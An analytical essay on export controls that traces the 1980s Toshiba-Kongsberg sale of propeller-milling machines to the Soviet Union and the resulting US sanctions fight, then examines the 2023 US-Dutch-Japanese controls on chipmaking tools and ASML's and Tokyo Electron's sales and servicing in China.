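In autumn 1979 a Soviet trade agency, Tekmashimport, asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, to find a maker of large computer-controlled milling machines, which carve metal into shape with a rotating cutter. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics group Toshiba Corporation held just over half the shares. The Soviet buyers wanted the electronic controls to come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned weapons maker. The Norwegian defence study *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988) reports that they also insisted on equipment too advanced for CoCom's rules to allow, but both companies went ahead with the sale.

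The deal involved little money, but it led to a fight in Washington that lasted more than a year. Some of the largest American companies took Toshiba's side in it.

### Nine axes declared as two

Toshiba Machine agreed in April 1981 to supply four machines for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each stood two storeys high and could shape a ship's propeller more than nine metres across. The machines controlled movement along nine axes at once, enough to cut the complicated curves of a propeller blade, whereas CoCom allowed sales of machines that controlled two. Kongsberg's part of the business was worth about $2 million.

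Toshiba Machine's export application described a simpler two-axis model for an electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that it was shipping the two-axis version of its controller. But the machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, where engineers from both firms installed them in 1983 and 1984. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the companies had downgraded the machines for export and that Kongsberg employees converted them back on arrival. In April 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more propeller machines, with five axes, for $10.7 million, and disguised them as drilling machines.

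Smugglers usually sent forbidden goods through third countries. Toshiba Machine shipped directly and relied on nobody comparing the machines with the forms. It was fairly unlikely to be caught, because Norway and Japan had few people overseeing exports. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, counts six officials overseeing export licences in Norway and 34 inspectors for CoCom goods in Japan, against 488 people in the US Commerce Department's licensing office.

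The contracts were trivial for Toshiba Corporation, which had worldwide revenue of $22 billion in 1986, but could matter a great deal to the people who signed them. Wicken found that Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy and made about 30 percent of its control-system sales in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Many European engineers and businessmen also thought CoCom's rules existed to protect American industry.

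### The French machines

French toolmakers had apparently sold the Soviet Union similar equipment years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* described an investigation by Toshiba's American lawyers, which the company published in September 1987. The investigation reported that Toshiba employees installing machines in the Soviet Union in 1983 had seen milling machines made by Forest Line, a French company. Forest Line's parent company said it knew of no such sale but did not rule out deliveries in the 1970s.

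Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had sold 140 controllers that ended up in the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Most went first to companies in other European countries, which fitted them to their own machines and re-exported them. A table in MDWiki's *Toshiba–Kongsberg scandal* lists nine Forest machines with four or five axes from 1975–76, three of which went to the same Baltic shipyard. The table draws on the police report but lacks a proper citation.

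The French sales do little to explain Toshiba Machine's first contract, because its employees saw the French machines two years after the company had signed. The sales may explain more about Kongsberg's conduct. If the table is right, Kongsberg's controllers ran the French machines, so the company had known since the mid-1970s that a CoCom member was allowing such sales.

In a 1976 case, an American toolmaker lost a Soviet order because it followed the rules. The firm, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then reversed its decision because a French company could supply them. CoCom rejected the request because France had never admitted to selling comparable presses. Investigators found that French exporters had sold such presses to the Soviet Union without asking CoCom.

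### How the sale came to light

Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, lost his job and reportedly threatened to expose the deal unless Toshiba paid him. Toshiba refused, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said instead that they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. *Hard Then, Harder Now* dates the discovery to 1987, when American analysts noticed advanced propellers on Soviet submarines, but this seems too late. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's account, reports that the United States confronted Japan in 1986 with intelligence about the machine tools.

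Japan denied the allegations then, and again in December 1986 and early 1987. Norway was also slow to act at first. Its defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, later explained that Washington had raised several earlier alarms about "wolves where there were no wolves". Both governments began serious investigations in the first months of 1987, Japan only after American newspapers began reporting the story. According to Wrubel, Toshiba Machine's managers had meanwhile burned incriminating files.

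### What the machines did for Soviet submarines

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, so a quieter propeller makes a submarine harder to track. American politicians said the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to make up for it. Other estimates of the damage ran from $1 billion to $100 billion.

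It is well established that the machines went to a naval shipyard and that Soviet submarines became quieter in the 1980s, but it is less certain that the machines caused the change. Norwegian defence researchers told the press that many small improvements had been halving the submarines' noise every three years. At that rate, a twentyfold reduction would take about 13 years. Wicken dates the steady improvement from the late 1960s, so most or all of the reduction could have happened before the first machine arrived. Propellers were also only one source of noise, and on nuclear submarines the machinery inside the hull was probably louder.

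American and Norwegian experts seem to have agreed that Soviet workers could already finish quiet propellers by hand, as American yards still largely did. But handwork was slow, and the Soviet navy had about 300 submarines, so the most plausible effect of the new machines was to let the shipyard make good propellers much faster. One US government source said in 1987 that the submarines became quiet only after the Toshiba machines arrived, but the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* later noted that US authorities had made conflicting statements about the timing.

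The damage estimates also came partly from people with a stake in defense spending. According to *The Toshiba Case*, many in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for much more money for submarines and anti-submarine technology. Yet even the lowest estimate, $1 billion, is about 35 times the $28 million that Toshiba Machine charged for all eight machines. A machine tool's price depends on production costs and competitors' prices, and has little to do with the military value of what the tool makes. A government that monitored only its largest exporters or largest contracts could easily have missed this sale.

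### Penalties in Japan and Norway

Japan's trade ministry barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, which probably cost the company over $100 million in sales. It also barred C. Itoh, the large trading house that had handled the export, from selling machine tools there for three months. Toshiba Machine's president and three other executives resigned. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned at the start of July 1987, just after a hostile vote in the US Senate.

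The criminal penalties were light. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences of ten months and a year. The court convicted them only of supplying parts and software after the sale, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale itself had run out.

Japan tightened its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Control Law, the statute it would use in 2023 to restrict chipmaking tools. The maximum prison term and the time limit for prosecution both rose from three years to five, and the ministry could ban an offender's exports for three years instead of one. The government also planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80.

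Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and charged its manager with giving false information to licensing officials. It proposed a new export control law that would extend the time limit for prosecution from two years to ten, and it proposed increasing licensing staff by about 50 percent. Prime Minister Gro Harlem Brundtland wrote to President Reagan, and Holst went to Washington to lobby Congress. Norway wanted to show that it could deal with the offence itself. Kongsberg had a contract to supply the US Navy with Penguin missiles, but it otherwise sold almost nothing in the United States and could not count on American customers to speak up for it.

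Most of these reforms came while Congress was still debating sanctions, so the threat of sanctions may have achieved more than the sanctions themselves. The White House took a similar view in a September 1987 statement (Reagan Library 1987). It praised the Japanese and Norwegian measures and opposed the bills in Congress, arguing that the real problem was allies' control systems.

### The fight over an import ban

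On 30 June 1987 the Senate rejected a permanent ban on Toshiba and Kongsberg products by 78 votes to 19. It then voted 92 to 5 for an amendment by Senator Jake Garn that would ban imports from both groups and all their subsidiaries for two to five years. The amendment also called for talks on compensating the United States for its extra defence costs. Some House members had already smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

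Wicken traces the anger partly to a Pentagon office that was fighting to keep American export controls strict. American exporters had been winning the argument for looser rules, but the scandal weakened their campaign, as Multinational Monitor reported at the time. The office probably leaked the story to the press. In Congress, the office gained support from two groups that usually disagreed about trade. Members who spoke for American exporters saw a chance to force open the Japanese market, while protectionists wanted to keep Japanese goods out of the United States.

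Toshiba first told reporters that a ban would barely affect its American operations. Within weeks it was warning that a ban would wipe out those operations and much of its customers' business. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* listed IBM, AT&T, Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and Xerox among the companies that bought its parts. Apple got its laser printers from a Toshiba subsidiary. Dataproducts, a Californian printer maker, used a Toshiba engine and said that without it "we wouldn't have a laser printer". Toshiba's officials estimated that a ban could affect up to 100,000 workers at American wholesalers and retailers, in addition to the 4,100 people it employed directly.

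These companies had more reason to fight than Toshiba's modest American sales suggest. The United States accounted for $2.6 billion of Toshiba's revenue in 1986, a little over a tenth of the total, but a computer maker without a second supplier might have to stop selling a product. Some companies kept quiet to prevent competitors from learning how dependent they were, so the public list of opponents was probably incomplete.

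The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions* reported from Justice Department records that Toshiba had paid $4.3 million to one law firm, Mudge Rose, for a year's work, and $261,000 to three others. The records did not yet include recent fees, and Toshiba's American subsidiary did not have to register its own lobbyists as foreign agents. Senator John Heinz put the full cost of the lobbying campaign at more than $9 million, which was about a third of one percent of Toshiba's American sales in 1986. The Mudge Rose lawyer who ran the campaign said that most of his firm's fee had paid for the internal investigation and for designing a strict export-control plan.

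Congress passed the trade act in August 1988 with much narrower sanctions, which Reagan put into force that December.

| | Senate amendment, June 1987 | Trade act, August 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary | Ban of two to five years | Ban of three years |
| Imports from the rest of both groups | Ban of two to five years | No ban |
| US government purchases | Ban covering both groups, with exemptions | Three-year ban covering both parents and the two subsidiaries, with exemptions |

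Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the United States banned all imports of Toshiba products, but the ban covered only Toshiba Machine's products. Toshiba Corporation was barred from government contracts worth about $100 million a year, roughly 4 percent of its American sales, but exemptions probably let it keep most of that business. A separate measure stopped military stores from selling Toshiba goods, except microwave ovens made in the United States, according to a note to the US Code on Justia, a legal website.

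It is hard to say how much of this was due to the companies that bought from Toshiba. The White House and the State, Defense and Commerce departments also opposed broad sanctions, and Japan's reforms had weakened the case for them. But the companies could talk to members of Congress about jobs in those members' districts more convincingly than Tokyo or the State Department could.

Toshiba claimed in its defence that the parent company had not known about its subsidiary's sale. In August 1987 the CIA told the White House that it had strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent itself had been transferring chip technology to Eastern Europe since 1979. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges* later gave details of the alleged transfers from congressional sources, including a complete chip factory for Czechoslovakia in 1979 and a more advanced assembly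 line for East Germany in 1986. Japan denied that the company had done anything wrong. The CIA analyst recalled heavy pressure from officials in Washington and Tokyo to soften the assessment. Members of Congress used the evidence against the administration, but it did not bring back the ban on the parent's products.

Congress set harsher penalties for future violations. The same act provided for sanctions of two to five years against any foreign firm whose later breach of CoCom rules substantially strengthened Soviet forces in certain critical technologies. The sanctions also applied to the firm's parent company (Justia, *2012 US Code*, 2012). Nobody could know in advance which firms the rule would affect, so no particular group of American buyers had a reason to lobby against it.

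## The 2023 US–Dutch–Japanese arrangement and the sales it left open

When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, Dutch and Japanese rules still allowed ASML and Tokyo Electron to sell most of their machines there. Toshiba Machine, by contrast, had broken a rule that Japan had accepted in CoCom. Within a year, Washington persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to add controls, but these were narrower than the American ones. Chinese spending on foreign tools rose by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024.

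*Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that the gap let Dutch and Japanese firms sell to customers that American firms largely had to turn away. Those sales did happen, but they explain only a small part of the rise. Chinese companies were also stockpiling tools ahead of new rules and building many factories for older types of chips.

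### From the American rules to the December 2024 exemptions

In 2019 Washington persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from sending an EUV machine to SMIC. ISDP (2023), a Stockholm research institute, notes that an American commission on AI and national security proposed in 2021 that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands adopt a presumption of denial for advanced chipmaking tools.

The Commerce Department consulted allies but acted alone when it issued its new rules on 7 October 2022. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (Allen and Benson, 2023) called this "a major diplomatic gamble".

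The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023, according to *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* by the American think tank Silverado. They did not publish its terms, so outsiders had to infer them from the rules that followed.

Japan announced its controls on 31 March 2023 and put them into force on 23 July. They covered 22 kinds of manufacturing equipment, half of them for depositing thin films, and one kind of inspection equipment. Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi explain in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan* that exporters needed an individual licence for about 160 countries, including China, but only a blanket licence for 42 others.

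The Dutch controls on ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion machines began on 1 September 2023, but ASML could go on shipping them to China until the end of the year. An older model, the NXT:1980i, remained available to most Chinese customers. The United States required licences only for sales to certain advanced factories, although the machine can help make chips at 7 nanometres, the most advanced level that China produces in quantity. After the American controls began, Chinese buyers had more than nine months before the Japanese controls started and almost 15 months before Dutch shipments of the best DUV machines stopped.

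In December 2024 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chipmaking tools. McGuire, a former White House official who had worked on the controls, testified to Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that American and allied firms had been using overseas subsidiaries to supply Chinese factories that the parent companies could not supply directly. The new rule closed that route for tools made in places such as Malaysia, Singapore and Israel. It exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had country-wide controls of their own. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt.

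The exemption left large differences in place. The table follows McGuire's comparison from November 2025.

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to anyone in China | Bars a list of tools needed for advanced chips | Bar much the same list |
| Sales to advanced Chinese chip factories | Bars all tools | Bar some additional advanced tools |
| Servicing at those factories | Bars it without a licence | Largely allow it |
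| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Bars sales to most of them | Allow sales, except of parts designed for tools on the list |

Servicing existing machines may matter most. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help, so maintenance by Dutch engineers may contribute more to advanced Chinese chip production than a year of new sales.

### Why American toolmakers wanted allies bound

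The three large American toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Tokyo Electron competes with all of them, mainly in etching, deposition and cleaning machines. ASML competes with them only in its smaller product lines, because no American company makes comparable lithography machines. A rule that stopped Lam from selling an etching machine to SMIC therefore gave Tokyo Electron a chance to make the sale, but hardly affected ASML's main business.

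American firms also worried about losing customers for good. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that unilateral American controls led Chinese chipmakers to "design out" American tools because they no longer trusted American suppliers to deliver. Another CSIS study, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, says this began before the main controls. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time on removing American technology, although no significant American controls applied to the company at the time.

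For several years American toolmakers could also protect their sales by shipping from abroad. CSIS found that the three companies' sales of chipmaking tools in China were 1.1 times American exports of such tools to China in 2016. By 2024 they were 3.1 times as large, so roughly two-thirds of the tools must have come from factories outside the United States. KLA's chief executive told investors in 2020 that a new rule would affect tools from its Californian factory, but the company also had factories in Singapore and Israel.

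The December 2024 rule made it much harder for American companies to avoid the controls by building machines in places like Singapore, but Tokyo Electron could still build machines in Japan without falling under them. As Washington tightened controls on American companies' foreign factories, those companies had more to gain from having the same controls applied to their rivals.

### What the toolmakers told Congress

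In November 2024 the Select Committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to five toolmakers about their sales to China. The five companies, Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, make 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking tools. All of them cooperated and supplied figures for their 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025. The committee showed each company the findings about that company before publishing them.

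Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five toolmakers' products and services in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. China accounted for 39 percent of the toolmakers' revenue, up from about 25 percent. Five Chinese chipmakers on American restriction lists, including SMIC's Beijing unit and YMTC, were among each toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers.

The committee also examined sales to customers that were already on one of these lists at the time of sale. In 2024 the three American firms together sold these customers $786 million of equipment, 56 percent less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, and the two firms' combined total had more than tripled. A note in the report, however, gives a 16 percent increase for the American firms on what appears to be the same measure. Both versions show a wide gap between American and non-American firms.

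The gap disappears on a broader measure that counts all sales to customers listed by February 2025, including sales made before the listing. These customers provided 20 percent of Lam and KLA's combined revenue in 2024 and 19 percent of ASML and Tokyo Electron's. The American firms made most of their sales to these Chinese companies before Washington listed them. Lam's sales to the group rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, even as its sales to companies already on the lists fell. The committee suspects that new Chinese firms were buying on behalf of restricted ones.

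The US government had also licensed many sales itself. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied 196 times for licenses to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 110 of the applications and denied 22. The rest were still pending or had been returned without a decision.

ASML's sales show how buyers adapted to a partial ban. The table gives China's share of the machines sold, by number rather than value. Dry lithography is older than immersion lithography.

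| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Chinese orders for two of the newly banned models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the permitted NXT:1980i nearly tripled. According to McGuire, China bought 90 immersion machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

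The committee objected to the rules themselves. It did not accuse any of the five companies of breaking American, Dutch or Japanese law, and it did not investigate whether they had. It recommended banning sales of a much wider range of tools to all of China, and using the foreign direct product rule against allied companies if their governments would not agree.

### How much was backfilling?

The tripling of ASML and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted customers greatly overstates how much business the two firms took from American rivals.

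Part of the increase in sales to restricted customers came from changes to the lists. YMTC joined the Entity List in December 2022, so few of its purchases before 2023 counted, and the total would have risen even if YMTC had bought the same amount every year. Another part came from a general rise in sales to China. Restricted customers' share of ASML and Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue grew by half while sales to them more than tripled, so the two firms' total Chinese revenue must have at least doubled. McGuire told Congress that their total Chinese revenue grew by only 50 percent, which misreads the committee's figure and makes the shift towards restricted customers look larger than it was.

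ASML also accounts for about 70 percent of the 2024 sales in question. Most of its business is lithography, where it had no American rival to take sales from. That leaves Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion, some of which probably came from machines that coat and develop wafers for lithography, which Applied Materials does not sell. Even the full $1.23 billion is only about 3 percent of what Chinese customers paid the five toolmakers in 2024.

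The true figure could easily be higher, because this estimate leaves out smaller Japanese suppliers and unlisted Chinese firms that switched suppliers in case they were listed next. But Chinese purchases from the five companies rose by about $15 billion between 2022 and 2024, and it would take a great deal of unrecorded switching to explain most of that increase.

The American companies' accounts also support this conclusion. CSIS found that their Chinese revenue grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are partly estimated. In 2024 they sold more than $20 billion of tools to China, more than ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. They kept the Chinese market, though they may have lost particular orders and might have grown faster without the controls.

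### Stockpiling and older chips

Customs figures fit well with stockpiling. The American rules seem to have reduced trade at first. In the last quarter of 2022, US exports of chipmaking tools to China fell by 50 percent from a year earlier and Dutch exports fell by 44 percent, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. Chinese buying then picked up as the allied controls approached. Asia Business Daily's *Due to US export restrictions, China stockpiles semiconductor equipment* reported that China's imports of tools from the Netherlands rose by 96 percent in the first eight months of 2023, just before the Dutch controls began.

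TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023) noted that tools take six months to a year to arrive, so many of the machines delivered in the summer of 2023 were probably ordered in 2022 in expectation of a ban. China's imports of chip-making equipment rose 14 percent in 2023, to nearly $40 billion, according to TrendForce's *China's Chip Equipment Imports Surge 14% to Nearly USD 40 Billion* (2024).

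The heads of the toolmakers ASML and ASM described the same behaviour in July 2024, when they told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they already had. CSIS took this to mean that many machines had not yet been installed.

Some toolmakers also told the committee that customers outside China had cut spending in 2023, which let them ship machines that Chinese companies had ordered in 2021 and 2022. The committee's totals support this account. If China's share of the five companies' revenue was 25 percent in 2022 and 39 percent in 2024, their sales to the rest of the world fell by roughly $9 billion between those years.

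Two econometric studies try to isolate the effect of the controls. One of them, *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, uses monthly trade data up to August 2024. It compares exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled chip-related products to China. After the American controls, tool exports to China from suppliers other than the United States were on average 66 percent higher than this comparison would predict, a difference of about $11 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan. American exports did not change significantly.

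The method cannot show how much of this large increase was backfilling, because it does not distinguish sales that American firms lost from machines bought early. The paper gives fear of further controls as one reason for the increase. The effect of the rules also could not be fully separated from a rise in Chinese demand for these particular tools. Allowing for changes in demand across broader groups of products lowered the estimate to about 37 percent. The paper's American figures cover only goods shipped from the United States. Exports from Singapore, which rose by 94 percent, included some machines from American-owned factories.

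Hayakawa and colleagues studied Japan's controls using data up to December 2023, and their results fit stockpiling better. Relative to comparable trade, Japanese tool exports to China rose by about 21 percent after Japan announced its controls and by about 75 percent after they took effect. The American rules of October 2022 had no consistent effect on Japanese exports. If Japanese firms had mainly been filling orders that American firms could not, the increase should have followed the American rules more closely.

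Japan's exports of chipmaking tools rose after it restricted some of them. Trade statistics put restricted and unrestricted tools into the same categories, and most of the tools were unrestricted, so the total could rise even if restricted exports fell. Chinese import records, which are more detailed, show a sharp fall in one kind of Japanese film-deposition equipment and a large rise in one kind of lithography machine. The extra lithography machines may have been older models, perhaps for making power chips for electric cars.

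McGuire cites figures showing that almost 60 percent of the older-chip factories that opened worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China. China made 34 percent of such chips in 2023 and may make 47 percent by 2027. The committee found that China's capacity for advanced processors had grown little since the controls began. Much of the spending therefore went to older chips, where the three governments had chosen to allow it.

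Stockpiling and expansion overlap, because a company planning a new factory may buy its machines two years early. A machine bought for an older production line can also end up on an advanced one. The committee therefore wanted country-wide bans even though backfilling was modest. A few dozen NXT:1980i machines on advanced lines could matter more for AI than billions of dollars of ordinary equipment.

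### Sales in 2025 and 2026

Chinese demand lasted longer than ASML expected. In July 2025 the company forecast that China would provide about 25 percent of its revenue that year, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). China's share of its machine sales was 33 percent for the year and 36 percent in the final quarter. The full-year share was still down from 41 percent in 2024, as ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* reported.

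China's share fell more because sales grew elsewhere than because sales to China dropped. ASML's total sales rose by 15.6 percent in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. If machine sales grew at the same rate, machine sales to China fell by about 7 percent. Taiwan's share doubled to 22 percent.

ASML expected a larger drop in 2026. It warned that Chinese sales would "decline significantly", as Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026) reported. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, later said China would account for around 20 percent of total sales in 2026, about the same as its share of outstanding orders, according to TrendForce. Total sales include servicing, so this figure is not quite comparable with the 33 percent for machines. Stockpiling would produce this kind of decline after years of early buying, even without new rules.

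In the first months of 2025, after Washington had added more chipmakers to its restriction lists, ASML and Tokyo Electron sold less to restricted customers than in 2024, though more than in 2022. The committee could not tell whether the drop was temporary or lasting.

Because of the AI boom, toolmakers lose less by giving up Chinese sales of advanced machines. Dassen told investors in 2024 that ASML plans around world demand for wafers and that it "doesn't matter" which country makes them. If a Chinese factory cannot buy a machine, the Taiwanese or American factory that takes over its production probably will. Such replacement sales are less likely for older chips, because companies outside China are reluctant to build factories that would compete with so much new Chinese capacity. A toolmaker that loses those sales may not find another buyer, so it has more reason to resist the wider bans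 the committee wants than it had to resist the 2023 controls.

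## The Netherlands: ASML and its government

American legislators who want wider bans on chipmaking tools need either the Dutch government to adopt them or an American rule that overrides it. The Dutch side of the argument is mostly about ASML, a company based in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven, that made a net profit of €9.6 billion in 2025. It employs more than 44,000 people, roughly half of them in the Netherlands, and buys from 5,100 suppliers worldwide, according to the *Strategic report* in its 2025 annual report. Some Dutch suppliers, such as the Eindhoven manufacturer VDL, build whole modules for its machines.

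Dutch ministers say that export controls apply to products, never to companies. In October 2024 Reinette Klever, then trade minister, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that officials define controlled goods as precisely as possible by technical parameters. This makes little practical difference for lithography, because ASML is the only Dutch company that makes such machines. Any line the ministry draws will fall between two ASML models, and ASML knows better than any official what each choice would cost. Klever also reported that contact with the affected companies had recently intensified. Her answers appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024).

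### Sales to China

The table gives ASML's total sales, including servicing. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from its earlier annual reports, and those for 2026 combine its January forecast with its later estimate of China's share.

| | Total sales (€ billion) | China's share | Sales to China (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21.2 | 14% | 2.9 |
| 2023 | 27.6 | 26% | 7.3 |
| 2024 | 28.3 | 36% | 10.2 |
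| 2025 | 32.7 | 29% | 9.5 |
| 2026 (expected) | 34–39 | about 20% | about 7–8 |

These shares are lower than China's share of machine sales because China accounts for a smaller part of ASML's servicing and upgrade business, which brought in €8.2 billion in 2025 according to ASML's *Financial performance*. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, applies China's 33 percent share of machine sales to total revenue, which overstates ASML's Chinese income by more than €1 billion.

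Sales to China in 2026 may be higher than the table suggests. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reported record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told investors in October that Chinese demand for tools remained strong and that new factories would support it in 2027 and beyond, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

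### Licensing decisions, 2019 to 2025

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV machine to SMIC. The machine contained too little American technology for the US government to block the sale under the rules of the time, so it had to persuade the Dutch government. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had raised the sale repeatedly and had shown Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report in July 2019. The licence expired in the summer of 2019. ASML applied for a new one, which the Dutch government neither granted nor publicly refused.

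IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes this as blocking the sale at the last minute. Letting the licence lapse also spared the government from announcing a policy against China. ASML lost an order worth about $150 million, but customers elsewhere were soon asking for more EUV machines than it could build. China has been barred from buying EUV machines since then. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China, which ASML denied.

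American officials found it harder to secure limits on DUV machines. In 2022 they pressed for a ban covering older immersion machines, while ASML wanted any limits to apply only to the newest. The Dutch rule that followed the January 2023 understanding covered only the three most advanced models, and ASML told investors that it expected no material effect. Allen and Goldston note that the Dutch government relied on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, so it didn't need other EU members to agree.

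ASML still held licences to deliver some of the restricted machines until the end of 2023. According to Bloomberg, American officials asked the company to cancel some of the last shipments. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had since withdrawn part of a licence for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The company said this affected only a few Chinese customers, but it had wanted to deliver the machines.

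By then the United States had also claimed control over shipments of two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese factories, so ASML needed permission from Washington to send them there from the Netherlands. On 7 September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to older lithography machines, including these two, which let ASML apply to The Hague instead. Klever explained that officials had come to see such machines as relevant to making advanced chips with military uses. ASML called the new requirement a technical change that would not affect its sales.

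Washington also wanted its allies to stop servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the Dutch government might let some licences for spare parts expire. Klever replied to MPs that requiring a licence did not mean refusing one. Laurens Dassen, the MP who had asked the questions, also complained of unfairness. He said American firms kept selling advanced etching machines to China after Washington had stopped the EUV sale, and lost that freedom in October 2022 only because Dutch companies had pressed for equal treatment. Klever would not discuss talks with other governments, so Dassen's account remains unconfirmed.

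In 2025 the Dutch government added certain measuring and inspection machines to its export controls. ASML dates the change from 15 January in its annual report, when the government announced it, but the amended regulation took effect on 1 April. In November the European Union copied some of the Dutch controls, including those on DUV immersion machines, into its own list. ASML reported that this changed nothing for the company, which already needed Dutch licences, but the EU listing prevents exporters from avoiding those controls by shipping from another member state. Washington's requests to the Dutch government this time are not public. In December 2024 a minister told the Tweede Kamer that such talks were confidential.

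ASML expected little financial effect from each of the export restrictions introduced between 2023 and September 2024. The government may have chosen restrictions that would do the company little harm. Chinese demand for the machines still permitted may also have been so strong that no narrow restriction could have hurt ASML much, since its sales to China rose by about 40 percent in 2024.

### What ASML's engineers do in China

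A lithography machine has to align each layer of a chip to within a few nanometres of the layer below. ASML notes that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter at this precision. Software measures the printed wafers and adjusts the machine for the next ones, while engineers recalibrate it and replace parts before they fail.

ChinaTalk's newsletter article *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which draws on conversations with people in government and industry, describes servicing ASML's machines as constant work. ASML keeps full-time staff at its customers' factories. One routine job is replacing the excimer laser that supplies a DUV machine's light. The lasers usually come from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, or from Japan's Gigaphoton.

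Without maintenance, a machine prints less accurately, so fewer of the chips on each wafer work, and eventually a worn-out part stops it. IO+ estimates that output would suffer after 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines would be unusable within a year, but it doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers are Chinese, and the factories could hire them directly if ASML had to leave.

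Parts would be harder to replace than people. The Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply light sources, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of other components. Chinese toolmakers are close to replacing foreign etching and deposition machines, though not in large numbers, but are much further behind in lithography. According to ChinaTalk, losing the use of ASML's machines could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

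About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so a ban on new sales would leave Chinese factories with working equipment for a long time. IO+ also reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. It puts the number of ASML machines in China at more than 300, but that must count only the more advanced models, because China bought nearly 250 ASML lithography machines of all kinds in 2024 alone, according to the House committee's figures.

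By a rough estimate from ASML's accounts, servicing and upgrades in China earned the company about €1.4 billion in 2025, or some 4 percent of its revenue. Its total sales to China were €9.5 billion, of which machines made up about €8.1 billion (33 percent of all its machine sales).

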